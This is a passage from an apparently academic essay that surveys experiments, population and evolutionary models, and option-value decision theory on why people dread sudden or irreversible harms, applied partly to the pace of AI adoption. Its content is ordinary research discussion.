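Those choices were hypothetical and affected strangers. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) studied what people do when they suffer the losses themselves. They analysed seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game for 400 rounds. In each round, players chose a house in one of three villages and earned points for living there. One village was safe. The other two gave more points but suffered disasters, and players whose houses were hit lost many points. The points determined a cash bonus, which averaged about $2.50.

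In one risky village, a disaster struck in one round out of 100 and hit 90% of the houses. In the other, a disaster struck in one round out of ten and hit 9% of them. In either village, a house therefore had a 0.9% chance of being hit in any round, and a hit did the same damage. The screen displayed these figures throughout the game.

After their first disaster, 52% of players in the village with rare, large disasters moved out, compared with 28% in the village with frequent, small ones. This looks like a bias, because each player's probability and size of loss were the same in both villages, and one disaster did not make the next more likely. About a fifth of the players hit by a large disaster paid a fee to move to the other risky village, which was just as dangerous.

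The effect was short-lived. Seventy per cent of players changed houses in the round after their first disaster, but only 25% did so in the next round. Over the whole game, players chose the two risky villages about equally often. The scale of a disaster therefore changed their immediate reaction but had very little effect on how much risk they took overall. However, players picked their own villages, so those who chose rare, large disasters may have differed from the others to begin with, which makes the comparison less reliable.

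Sometimes a disaster in the game struck other houses in a player's village but missed the player's own, which served as a kind of warning. These near misses made players more likely to move, by 14 percentage points after a large disaster and 8 after a small one, compared with 53 and 45 points after a direct hit. Disasters in a different village had no detectable effect. If people respond to real hazards in the same way, most will react only once they have been hurt, which is too late if the harm is irreversible.

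### The same trend as a slope and as a step

The same gradual change can look slow or abrupt depending on how it is graphed. Suppose a town's winters warm steadily over eighty years, with the usual year-to-year variation, and its lake freezes only when the winter average falls below −2°C. A plot of the temperatures shows a gentle slope with a lot of scatter. A plot that marks each winter as "frozen" or "not frozen" looks more like two separate periods, an early one when the lake nearly always froze and a late one when it hardly ever did.

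*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports a series of experiments on this contrast with 799 participants. In the main design, each person saw a graph of either the temperature history or the freezing history of a fictional town, with the strength of the trend matched between the two graphs. People who saw the freezing history thought climate change had affected the town more, by 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the freezing history would rate the impact higher than a randomly chosen viewer of the temperature history about 61% of the time.

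The researchers suspected that the frozen-or-not display creates an illusion of a sudden shift. In a follow-up, they asked 398 people whether they saw a marked change at some point in the record, and in which year. Those who saw the freezing history were more likely to report a change, and they agreed more closely on the date. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's own account of the project, these participants also thought the temperature had changed more, although their graph did not show temperatures.

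Here people were more alarmed when the change looked sudden, although the underlying trend was the same. We can't conclude from this alone which group was wrong, because viewers of the gentle slope may have underestimated the change. The two graphs also differ in more than apparent speed. A lake that no longer freezes means no more skating, which is easier to picture than a rise of two degrees, and the researchers accept that emotional connection and needing less mental effort may have contributed to the effect. A stricter test would show the same quantity, such as the town's income, falling by the same total amount either in one year or over forty.

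The team began with the more worrying idea that people reset their sense of what is normal every few years and so never notice how much they have lost to slow change. If so, people would be less likely to notice a slow harm in time. But the graphs do not test this idea, because they show the whole history at once and participants could not get used to each stage before seeing the next. Someone living through the change would have to rely on memory, and might notice even less.

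### Earlier dates for AI

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied the predicted date of a harm from AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read no forecast. Everyone then said when they expected automation to affect their own job and other people's, how much they worried about it, and which government responses they supported.

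Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found somewhat more concern about unemployment than in the control group, but no change in the policies people wanted. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast on its own significantly raised worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable than one of disruption within two years.

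Retraining and limits on automation are attempts at correction, so people with less time to prepare might be expected to want them more urgently. Some participants may have reasoned that way while others decided it was already too late for retraining to help, and the two reactions could have cancelled out. If many did not believe the 2026 forecast, the experiment did not really change how much warning they thought they had. Menon and Zhang did not test whether participants believed the forecasts, so their data cannot separate these explanations.

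When a harm begins is also different from how suddenly it happens. Job losses that start in 2026 could still take half a century. The experiment is evidence that a closer deadline does little to change policy preferences, at least when people read about it in a short text. It does not show whether they would respond differently to a sudden loss of control than to a gradual one.

### Stopping a harm and undoing it

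The studies of accidents and disease all concern deaths, which are irreversible however they are grouped. None of the experiments described here varies whether people can undo a loss while keeping its speed the same. Few let participants stop a harm. People rate their fear or choose between schemes whose results the experimenter has already fixed. The players in Liang and colleagues' game can move house to avoid the harm, but they can't stop it.

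A game that Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced in 2008, which Rheinberger and Treich also describe, does let people prevent a collective loss. Six players receive €40 each and decide in each of ten rounds how much to pay into a common fund. They cannot talk to one another. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose what they have left. Each player is sure to keep €20 if everyone pays €2 a round, whereas each keeps €4 on average if nobody pays anything.

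Only half of the ten groups reached the target. Of the three steps of correction, noticing and effectiveness were certain, because everybody knew about the danger from the start and the remedy was sure to work. The chance of correction, about 50%, therefore depended entirely on whether the players acted together in time. When later researchers let the players communicate, the success rate rose dramatically. Like the flat owners with the leaking roof, the groups that failed had enough warning and still did not pay. But the loss always came all at once at the end, and the researchers did not compare it with a loss that built up from round to round.

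Liang and colleagues' villages could be adapted to separate speed from reversibility. Fire would destroy all the houses in a single round in two villages, and a few houses per round over fifty rounds in two others, with the same total loss of points. Players could pay to rebuild one village in each pair, while the other's plots would stay empty for the rest of the game. If fear follows expected harm, players should pay most to protect the villages that nobody can rebuild, regardless of how fast they burn. If they pay more to protect the fast-burning villages even when rebuilding is possible, they are responding to speed. Players would also need the same warning time and an equally effective defence against both kinds of fire, so that speed did not change the chance of correction.

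## Population models: when deaths at once do more damage than deaths over time

Experiments can measure how people feel about a sudden loss, but not whether it does more damage than a slow one. Bodemer and colleagues studied this question with a model of population growth, and McNamara and colleagues with a model of natural selection. Both teams conclude that extra fear of mass deaths can make sense, but for different reasons, and neither reason depends on speed in the way it first appears to.

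### Five deaths in a population of forty

Bodemer and colleagues begin with an imaginary population of 40 people, ten in each of four age groups: children, young adults, older adults and the elderly. At each step the elderly die, everyone else moves up one group, and each young adult has one child, so the population stays at 40.

Suppose a disaster kills five of the ten young adults at step 1, which reduces the population to 35. At step 2 the five victims and the five children they would have had are missing from the population, so it falls to 30. It stays at 30 for good, because each small generation has an equally small generation of children. If a disease instead kills one young adult at each of steps 1 to 5, the population falls to 39, 37, 35, 33 and 31, and reaches 30 at step 6.

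Both populations end up at the same size, but the one hit by the disaster gets there sooner. Summed over all steps, its shortfall is 20 larger. Bodemer and colleagues call this 20 "people-years", although each step moves everyone up a 20-year age group and so is closer to a generation than a year. They use this gap as their basic argument for calling the greater fear of disasters ecologically rational.

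However, the size of the gap depends on when the disaster happens. Each young adult's death leaves the population one person smaller in that step and two people smaller in every later step. The table shows the total shortfall this rule gives over steps 1 to 6 for disasters at different times.

| When the five young adults die | Total shortfall, steps 1 to 6 |
|---|---|
| All at step 1 | 55 |
| All at step 2 | 45 |
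| All at step 3 | 35 |
| One at each of steps 1 to 5 | 35 |
| All at step 4 | 25 |
| All at step 5 | 15 |

A disaster at step 3 does exactly as much damage as the disease, and a disaster at step 5 does 20 less. If the disaster is equally likely to strike at any of the five steps, its expected damage is 35, the same as the disease's. The original gap of 20 therefore exists because four of the five deaths happen earlier, not because they happen together.

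Earlier deaths are a greater loss, so their timing belongs in L, the size of the loss in the formula for expected harm. But slow and sudden hazards rarely start at the same time. Air pollution is killing people this year, while a city's next great earthquake may be forty years away. In that case, the slow hazard causes the earlier deaths.

### The larger simulations

Bodemer and colleagues then ran three sets of more detailed simulations. The first used a population of 160 people, two of every age from 0 to 79. Either a disaster killed half of one age group at once, or a slow hazard killed the same number from that group over ten years. They varied which age group was hit and whether the population was growing, stable or shrinking, and ran each of the 24 scenarios 500 times.

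When the victims were children or young adults, the disaster caused a greater loss of people-years than the slow hazard, and the difference lasted for the whole simulated century. When the victims were older, the difference was smaller, shrank with time and "sometimes even became positive", meaning that the slow hazard did more damage. This conflicts with the researchers' remark that the disaster was worse in all their simulations, though they allow that other assumptions could reverse the result.

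The victims' remaining lifespans probably explain the exceptions. In the model everyone dies after their 79th year, so a victim in the oldest group loses about ten years on average, whether the death comes in the first year or the tenth. Victims in this group would also have had no more children. Within about thirty years all the victims would have died anyway, so the two hazards then differ very little, and chance can determine which appears to do more damage.

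The second set of simulations used the size and age structure of the United States population in 2010. They compared a disaster that killed 20% of one age group at once with a slow hazard that killed the same number over ten years. The disaster caused a greater loss of people-years for every age group, and the difference was largest for children and young adults.

The third set ignored age and used a standard equation from ecology, in which a population grows towards a maximum size. The population started at 100 people, with a maximum of 10,000. The disaster killed 30% of them, and the slow hazard was meant to kill the same number over ten years. Over a century, the disaster led to the loss of 906 more person-years than the slow hazard in a growing population, 355 more in a constant one and 137 more in a shrinking one.

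The middle figure is too large for a single pair of events with equal death tolls. In an otherwise constant population, thirty sudden deaths leave 27 fewer people alive after one year than a hazard that kills three people a year. The gap shrinks to 24 after the second year and to zero after the tenth, and the yearly gaps add up to 135. The equations in Bodemer and colleagues' article may explain the larger figure. Read literally, they make the slow hazard kill 3% of the current population each year, which comes to about 26 deaths over ten years because the population is shrinking. The other four people would then survive in the slow version and widen the gap every year. If the simulation worked this way, it did not compare equal tolls.

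In the third set, the two hazards could begin at any point in the century but always began together. All three sets therefore share the head start that produced the gap in the 40-person example.

Bodemer and colleagues' second argument concerns the victims' ages. They point out that pandemics, earthquakes and terrorist attacks are more likely than diabetes, cancer or heart attacks to kill children and young adults. A hazard that kills the young does more damage to a population, because the population also loses the children they would have had. But malaria, a slow hazard, kills mostly small children, so by this argument it should frighten people more than a sudden disaster that kills the same number of pensioners.

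### Why shared deaths count for more

McNamara and colleagues agree that some causes of death should frighten people more than others, but they think Bodemer's team used the wrong measure, the number of people-years lost. That number depends on how long the researcher keeps counting, and it covers a whole population, such as everyone in the United States, whereas natural selection depends on how fast a particular gene spreads compared with its rivals. They therefore follow only the people who carry a gene that influences how they respond to risk.

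For these carriers, bad luck in finding food is an independent risk and a storm is an aggregate risk. The difference matters because populations grow by multiplication, so a bad year does more harm than an equally good year can repair. *Periodic catastrophes over human evolutionary history are necessary to explain the forager population paradox* (Gurven and Davison, 2019) gives the example of a population of 1,000 that alternately grows by 1% one year and shrinks by 1% the next. After a century, it has 995 people.

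When deaths are independent, the death rate varies little from year to year. If each of many carriers has a 3% chance of dying in any year, close to 3% of them die every year. Storms with the same average death rate can kill nobody for decades and then kill most of the carriers in one night.

To compare the two risks, McNamara and colleagues average the growth of the logarithm of the number of carriers, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. Let N be the number of carriers. They pass on the gene at rate R and die independently at rate M_D, so between catastrophes ln N rises by R − M_D each year. Catastrophes strike λ times a year on average, and each kills a share p of the carriers. N then drops to (1 − p)N, and ln N changes by ln(1 − p), which is a negative number. The average long-run growth rate is therefore

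r = R − M_D + λ ln(1 − p)

A carrier's average yearly chance of dying in a catastrophe is M_C = λp. Replacing λ with M_C/p gives

r = R − (M_D + α × M_C), where α = −ln(1 − p)/p

The inflation factor α measures how much more a catastrophe slows the spread of the gene than independent deaths at the same average rate would. For example, a catastrophe that kills 60% of the carriers every twenty years causes an average death rate of 3% a year, but α is about 1.53, so the gene spreads as slowly as it would if independent causes killed 4.6% a year.

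| Share killed, p | Inflation factor, α | Years for survivors to regrow at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 69 |
| 0.6 | 1.53 | 92 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 4.65 | 461 |

### Recovery starts from the survivors

The last column of the table shows where the inflation comes from. The survivors need growth of −ln(1 − p) to return the population to its original size. Dividing this by the growth rate gives the recovery time, and dividing it by p gives α. So α is the regrowth needed per death, and it rises with the share killed because fewer people are left to regrow the population.

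A catastrophe that kills 99% of a population kills only a tenth more people than one that kills 90%, but at the same growth rate, recovery takes twice as long. If the population grows by 1% a year, the survivors need about 230 years just to reach the number that the smaller catastrophe would have left alive. Slower growth makes recovery much longer. Gurven and Davison cite an estimate that the human population grew by about 0.072% a year between 7,000 and 500 years ago. At that rate, a population would need about 3,200 years to recover from a 90% loss.

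As p approaches 1, α grows without limit, which corresponds to irreversibility because a population with no survivors never recovers. The formula therefore supports one part of the case for dread, that a catastrophe with few survivors is worse than one would judge from its death toll. This applies only when the share killed is very large. At a loss of 10%, the correction is about 5%.

Even so, α is an imperfect measure of irreversibility because the model assumes that survivors multiply as fast after the catastrophe as people did before it. A storm might slow population growth by ruining fields, or speed it up by leaving more land for each family. The model also assumes there are always enough carriers for individual luck to average out. If only six people survive, a few accidents can end the line, so α understates the damage from the worst catastrophes.

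Both models count deaths, so neither applies directly to the two AI stories, in which everyone stays alive but loses influence. The closest counterpart to the survivors might be the people and institutions that could still restore human control. A process that left one in ten of these institutions would be much harder to reverse than one that left half, but neither model shows whether or how quickly lost control would return.

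### The same loss over forty years

In McNamara and colleagues' model, a catastrophe kills all its victims at once. To find out whether the speed matters, we can replace some of the storms with long droughts. Suppose that in one region a storm strikes once every two hundred years and kills 60% of the carriers in a night. In another region, a drought strikes equally often and adds about 2.3 percentage points to everyone's annual death rate for forty years. Someone alive when the drought starts has a 60% chance of dying from it, if nothing else kills them first.

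Whether the deaths come in a storm or in a drought that lasts a generation, the gene is left with 40% of the carriers it would otherwise have had. This lowers ln N by 0.92 in both cases, so the long-run growth rate is the same and the drought deserves the same extra weight as the storm. A car crash is over in a second but deserves no extra weight, because it strikes one family independently of the rest. In this model, deaths do more damage when the carriers share the danger and it kills a large proportion of them.

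A result in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (Robatto and Szentes, 2017) seems to contradict this. In the paper's model, evolution favours the same attitude to shared changes in birth and death rates as to independent risks, but less tolerance of natural disasters that reduce the population instantly. That seems like a reason to fear sudden losses more.

The difference depends on what we hold equal between the two cases. A death rate of 1.5% a year for forty years adds up to 60%, but it kills only about 45% of the people alive at the start, because in later years the rate applies only to the survivors. A disaster that kills 60% in one night has the same average rate over the forty years, but it is worse because each person is more likely to die. The difference disappears if we make each person's chance of dying equal, as in the storm and the drought.

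Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, make the general point that the same gamble can look harmful or neutral depending on whether researchers describe it by the factor that multiplies the population or by the population's growth rate, because each description implies a different risk-free case for comparison. In one example, where people live for one or two periods, shared uncertainty about the chance of surviving to the second period slows growth, while shared uncertainty about the death rate between the periods speeds it up.

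Robson and Samuelson also show that shared and independent risk differ again once the model includes age. If women start having children at 15, a population grows more slowly when its birth rate fluctuates for everyone at once than when the rate is steady at the same average. With birth rates typical of poorer modern societies, this justifies extra caution of 0.66 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (the full logarithmic penalty). Shared changes in death rates do not slow growth in the same way, and can even be favourable. These results are for conditions that change rarely and therefore last a long time, so shared swings in fertility can deserve extra caution without being sudden.

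### How large was the factor in human history?

McNamara and colleagues' theory explains a strong fear of shared danger only if our ancestors often faced catastrophes that killed a large proportion of them. Gurven and Davison provide some evidence that they did. Hunter-gatherer populations studied in the twentieth century typically grew by more than 1% a year, which would turn 100 people into 7.5 billion in less than two thousand years. This did not happen, so something must have held numbers down. Gurven and Davison tested several explanations on data from ten small-scale societies and found that the most realistic was occasional catastrophes combined with somewhat lower fertility or higher mortality.

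The same research suggests that the typical catastrophe was too small to produce a large α. Gurven and Davison cite an analysis of 117 epidemics that followed contact with outsiders in Greater Amazonia, in which about 30% of a population died on average. That gives an α of 1.19, and they regard these epidemics as a possible extreme. Many of the populations were growing again within a decade. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* simulates how people first settled the landmass that is now Australia and New Guinea. It assumes catastrophes that kill about half the people in an area, which gives an α of 1.39. With an α of this size, natural selection would favour treating a shared danger as 20 to 40% worse than an independent one, but not avoiding a shared danger in order to face an independent one that is several times as deadly.

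But averages may understate the danger to a single band. Gurven and Davison cite simulations in which local bands died out after 533 years on average. If all the carriers of a new gene lived in one band, a raid or a flood could have killed nearly all of them, and α would have been far higher than 1.4.

Much therefore depends on how often people moved between bands. McNamara and colleagues accept that when carriers are scattered, a disaster in one band affects only a few of them and acts more like an independent risk. Present-day hunter-gatherers often move between groups, which would weaken the case for strong dread, though scattered bands may still suffer the same drought.

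Heller and Robson (2021), in *Evolution, heritable risk, and skewness loving*, simulate the effect of movement between family lines. They placed 3,000 people in 300 lines and let each line's birth rate switch at random between 0% and 2% a year, with a death rate of 1.4%. When people rarely moved between lines, a few lucky lines came to contain most of the population, and the whole population died out when their luck changed. When people moved more often, the population survived and grew slowly. Each line faced the same kind of risk in both cases, but it became an aggregate risk when people rarely moved.

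### A fear that once paid off

Even if dread of shared dangers helped genes to spread, it may not have protected the people who felt it. McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between travelling by car and by plane. Carriers of a gene must make a journey every week, and the gene determines the probability that each carrier flies. Each driver dies with probability μ, independently of the others. Everyone who flies that week takes the same plane, which crashes with probability λ, killing them all.

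If driving is safer than flying, the gene spreads fastest when every carrier drives. If flying is safer, it spreads fastest when a proportion p* = 1 − λ/μ of the carriers fly and the rest drive, where λ/μ is the risk of flying divided by the risk of driving. If driving is ten times as dangerous as flying, for example, the best mix is 90% flying and 10% driving. On average, almost as many carriers then die in the air as on the road, and total deaths are 1.9 times what they would be if everyone flew. The gene still spreads faster with this mix because a crash never kills every carrier.

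Each driver takes ten times the risk of a plane passenger, and the benefit is that the gene survives in somebody, so it would be strange to call driving safer or to recommend it. The model also doesn't imply that everybody should dread aggregate risks. In *Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion*, Heller and Nehama (2021) find that a population facing aggregate risks grows fastest when its members differ in risk aversion. The boldest value a gamble at its ordinary average, and the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, which is lower. For an even chance of one child or three, these are 2 and 1.5.

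Modern air travel also doesn't meet the model's conditions. An ordinary plane carries a tiny share of anyone's relatives, so McNamara and colleagues conclude that avoiding planes makes evolutionary sense only for someone travelling with a substantial proportion of their close kin. Everyone else does better to choose the safer option. Giving up flying after September 11 did not benefit the people who died on the roads as a result, and in most cases it brought no evolutionary advantage either.

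Attitudes to risk can outlast the conditions that favoured them. Heller and Robson expect evolved attitudes to persist today because genes change slowly. *To maximize or randomize?* applies the same idea to a simple game in which each player's outcome is independent of everyone else's. It argues that people may not be able to tell shared risks from independent ones, and that preferences suited to shared risks can look irrational when people apply them to independent ones.

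If modern fear followed the logic of α, it would depend on the proportion of a group that a hazard kills. A hundred deaths in a band of 150 give an α of 1.65, while a hundred deaths in a city of a million give an α of almost exactly 1. A plateau at around 100 deaths, like the one in the experiments on fear, may be reasonable for people who live in small bands. In a large country, it gives too much weight to disasters that kill hundreds of people and may give too little to a threat to most of the population, which deserves far more.

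Robson and Samuelson suggest that people might sense aggregate risk without doing any arithmetic, by taking a feeling of control as a sign that a risk is independent. A seemingly irrational fear of uncontrollable hazards could then once have worked as a fear of shared ones, which would fit the surveys in which control belongs to the dread factor. But the sign is unreliable. A passenger alone in a taxi has no control over the driver, yet a crash would kill only the two of them, so relying on a feeling of control makes the passenger too afraid. It also leaves families who fish the same lake not afraid enough, because each decides how much to catch but together they can empty it.

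## Decision theory: what warning time and reversibility are worth

In the population models, nobody can wait for a better storm forecast before choosing where to live. Economists who study irreversible decisions start with the choice of whether to wait. They calculate how much people should give up now to be able to change their minds later, which puts a value on both warning time and reversibility.

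### Keeping a choice open

In a classic 1974 example, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered an authority that must either preserve a redwood forest for recreation or open it to clear-cutting. Clear-cutting is irreversible, and the authority does not yet know how much the forest will be worth to later visitors. Arrow and Fisher showed that the authority should require a larger benefit from logging than a plain comparison of expected benefits would, because felling the trees removes the chance to decide later with better information. The value of keeping a choice open until more is known is called option value.

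The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide from an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, gives a simplified version with numbers. The authority can wait for one period and find out whether the forest contains something precious, such as useful genetic material. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it after the wait is worth 140 either way. An authority that waits can therefore get 320 or 140, while one that has promised to preserve the forest for ever gets 320 or 60. Whether waiting also beats clearing the forest immediately depends on the probabilities and on what the land would earn in the meantime.

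This reasoning requires that the benefits are uncertain, that at least one choice is irreversible, and that people can learn something while they wait. It applies even if they are not averse to risk. The OECD guide notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

Few studies have measured how large option value is in practice. A study of Costa Rican forests found that option value justified extra conservation, but mattered much less than accurate ordinary estimates of the forests' value. In a small Iowa study, researchers asked 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, either immediately or after a year in which they could learn more. The compensation respondents implicitly required for giving up that year of learning came to more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

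### A two-period example

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology today and earn 10 from it in the first period. In the second period, there is a 0.8 probability that the technology proves sound and yields 40, and a 0.2 probability that it proves harmful and causes a loss of 100. The numbers are invented, and the company counts harm to everyone as its own loss.

| Policy | Calculation | Expected value |
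|---|---|---|
| Deploy now with no way back | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 | 12 |
| Wait, learn which kind it is, deploy only if sound | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Deploy now, stop in time if it is harmful | 10 + 0.8 × 40 | 42 |

Extra time is valuable only if it brings knowledge that people can act on. Waiting costs the company 10, the first period's earnings, and gives it a chance to avoid an expected loss of 20. If it learns nothing while it waits, it loses the 10. If it has probability x of learning, waiting is worth 12 + 20x, which is more than the 22 from deploying irreversibly only when x exceeds 0.5.

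Deploying with the power to stop is the best policy in the table, but only because the table assumes the stop always works. Let y be the chance that people detect the harm and shut the technology down in time. Deploying is then worth 22 + 20y. A successful stop needs all three steps of correction, so if each step has a 70% chance, y is 34% and deploying is worth about 29, which is less than the 32 from waiting with certain learning.

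However, it would be unfair to assume that the company that waits learns perfectly while the company that deploys stops clumsily. If x and y are equal, deploying is always better by 10. Waiting is better only when x exceeds y by more than 0.5, so the case for waiting depends on how much easier it is to refuse a technology than to withdraw one that people already use.

The stop must be more reliable when the possible harm is larger. If the harmful version causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, deploying irreversibly is worth −158, and a company that can learn nothing should never deploy. For deploying with a stop to beat waiting with certain learning, the stop must work more than 95% of the time, up from 50% when the loss is 100.

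The speed of the harm does not enter these calculations. The loss of 100 could arrive overnight or build up over decades, and the difference would matter only if it changed x, y or the date of the loss. A slow harm is more tolerable if its slowness raises the chance of stopping it, but that claim needs evidence.

### Two meanings of "irreversible"

So far "no way back" has meant that the company cannot switch the technology off. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A law against irreversible harm would forbid everything if it defined "irreversible" this way.

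Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility. In economics, an irreversible decision gives up flexibility, and it is worth paying a premium to keep that flexibility while knowledge is growing. The second meaning comes from environmental ethics. When a species of tiger dies out, people lose something unique that neither money nor another animal can replace. Sunstein argues that such a loss is different in kind, though he does not think such things are infinitely valuable, since people trade them off against other goods all the time. The difference changes how people should think about the loss but does not determine a particular premium for avoiding it.

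The two meanings of irreversibility affect different parts of the formula for expected harm. Lost flexibility lowers q, the chance of correction, while uniqueness affects L, the size of the loss, and makes it harder to measure. The gradual AI story involves both, because people lose the ability to fix later mistakes and also lose influence over their own future, which comfort may not replace. An analyst who measured L by living standards alone would record almost no loss, because many people in that story live well.

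A permanent harm is not necessarily serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but it doesn't call for a special policy to prevent it. Sunstein therefore treats irreversibility partly as an amplifier, which worsens harms that are already large.

Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. A country that replaces its coal plants to slow climate change cannot recover the money if warming turns out to be mild, and if it builds nuclear plants instead, it takes on other lasting risks. The judge Richard Posner has argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to limit warming more cheaply later. Fisher had already pointed out that, in the abstract, the same theory could justify either acting sooner or waiting until people know more, and money sunk into emission controls is also hard to recover. Sunstein thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the investment, but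 he concludes this by comparing the losses on each side, not from irreversibility alone. Delaying the deployment of AI also causes irreversible losses. If a system would have found a treatment two years earlier, the patients who died in those two years cannot be brought back.

Some decisions that are reversible in theory become irreversible in practice. American law requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they commit to a project. In a 1989 case, Judge Stephen Breyer explained that a study made afterwards is a poor substitute because people are deeply reluctant to tear down what they have already built. An agency could physically demolish a nearly finished road, but the chance that anyone will agree to do so falls with every mile built. In the two-period example, this would lower y as deployment went on.

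Flexibility can also be a disadvantage. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to make a bad choice when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of committing in advance "precommitment value", and regulators may want it if they expect to be short-sighted or to give in to lobbying. This matters for slow harms because each step can look harmless. A rule adopted early, such as a requirement that human judges decide criminal cases, may prevent a change that regulators would eventually accept if they decided afresh every year. The same rule would do harm if AI judges turned out to be much fairer.

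### When irreversibility is no reason for more caution

Arrow and Fisher's result, which the economist Claude Henry also reached in 1974, covers all-or-nothing choices and benefits that rise in proportion to the size of a project. Most decisions, however, are about how much to do. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) review such decisions in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They define the irreversibility effect to mean that the more people expect to learn before the second decision, the more freedom their first decision should leave them.

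In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein gave a condition for predicting whether the expectation of learning will make the first step larger or smaller. It depends on how the gain from a slightly larger first step varies with the probabilities people will hold after learning. If the gain is a concave function of those probabilities (its graph bends downwards), better information calls for a smaller first step, or at least not a larger one. If the graph bends upwards, better information calls for a larger one. Whether the cautious choice is the smaller or the larger step depends on the problem.

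Epstein's savings example shows how the irreversibility effect can fail. A family divides its wealth among three years. Its first-year savings earn a known return, but the return on its second-year savings is uncertain, and the family learns about it before deciding how much to save that year. Saving more in the first year keeps more choices open, so under the irreversibility effect a family expecting good information should save more that year.

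This holds if the family does not mind eating less in one year and more in another. But suppose a lean year hurts so much that eating well later cannot make up for it. The family expects to be better off in the last two years, because better information will let it use its savings more efficiently. It therefore eats more and saves less in the first year, so the prospect of learning leads to a less flexible choice.

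In simulations over a wide range of values, Narain and colleagues found that the failure came from the family's unwillingness to shift consumption between years and did not depend on how much the family disliked risk. Standard models describe both with the same number, but they used a more general model that separates the two. They consider the failure a special case, because most analyses add up benefits over time. It may be less unusual for people who urgently need what a technology offers, since someone with a fatal illness cannot trade a treatment this year for a better one in ten years.

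Their second exception, which comes from Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, requires benefits that rise, fall and rise again as a project grows. They consider such benefits unusual and show that the effect can still hold in such cases.

Other apparent exceptions come from misjudging which choice is flexible. A bakery, for example, might have to buy its ovens before it knows the price of bread but be able to hire bakers afterwards. Buying few ovens leaves it more freedom if extra bakers can easily make up for missing ovens, but otherwise it needs plenty of ovens to be able to bake a lot when the price is high. Epstein saw that the prospect of learning could push a firm's purchases either way and concluded that the effect had failed. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce, and find that in each case the prospect of learning moves the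 firm towards the more flexible choice. Going slowly therefore does not always keep options open. A country that refuses to build any AI of its own, for instance, might later depend entirely on foreign systems it cannot control.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The two-period example takes learning as given. But whether to delay a dangerous technology depends heavily on how learning happens, and two economic models of AI lead to different recommendations because their assumptions about it differ.

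Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse, whose damage would grow with the technology's capabilities. If the disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Society learns about the danger only from the passage of time. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would then strike. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, so μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ).

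The best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and to speed up once a disaster seems unlikely. In their illustration, μ starts at 20%, a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average, half of the adopting sectors could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

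Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that its disasters would be worse. The other is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of the total. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth justifies faster adoption. They also find that private firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, and they suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a fixed time.

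Their assumption that people learn just as quickly without using the technology is open to doubt. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by doing. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the scale of its adoption in the first period, from 0 for none to 1 for full adoption.

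Being able to abandon a technology is a reason to adopt it faster. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 40% chance that the technology is harmful and also does damage of 3. One period of adoption has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. People continue only if it isn't, so the second period adds an expected 0.6 and the total is +0.4. Adopting a technology that one expects to do net harm can therefore be sensible if the expected loss is small compared with the value of finding out.

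If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from it can make a regulator more or less cautious, depending on how worried the regulator was to begin with. With the same benefit and damage, a regulator who put the chance of harm at 30% and could learn nothing would adopt fully, while one who put it at 35% would not adopt at all. In Gans's model, when adoption itself brings information, the first regulator adopts at about 58% of full scale and the second at about 46%, so both run a large trial.

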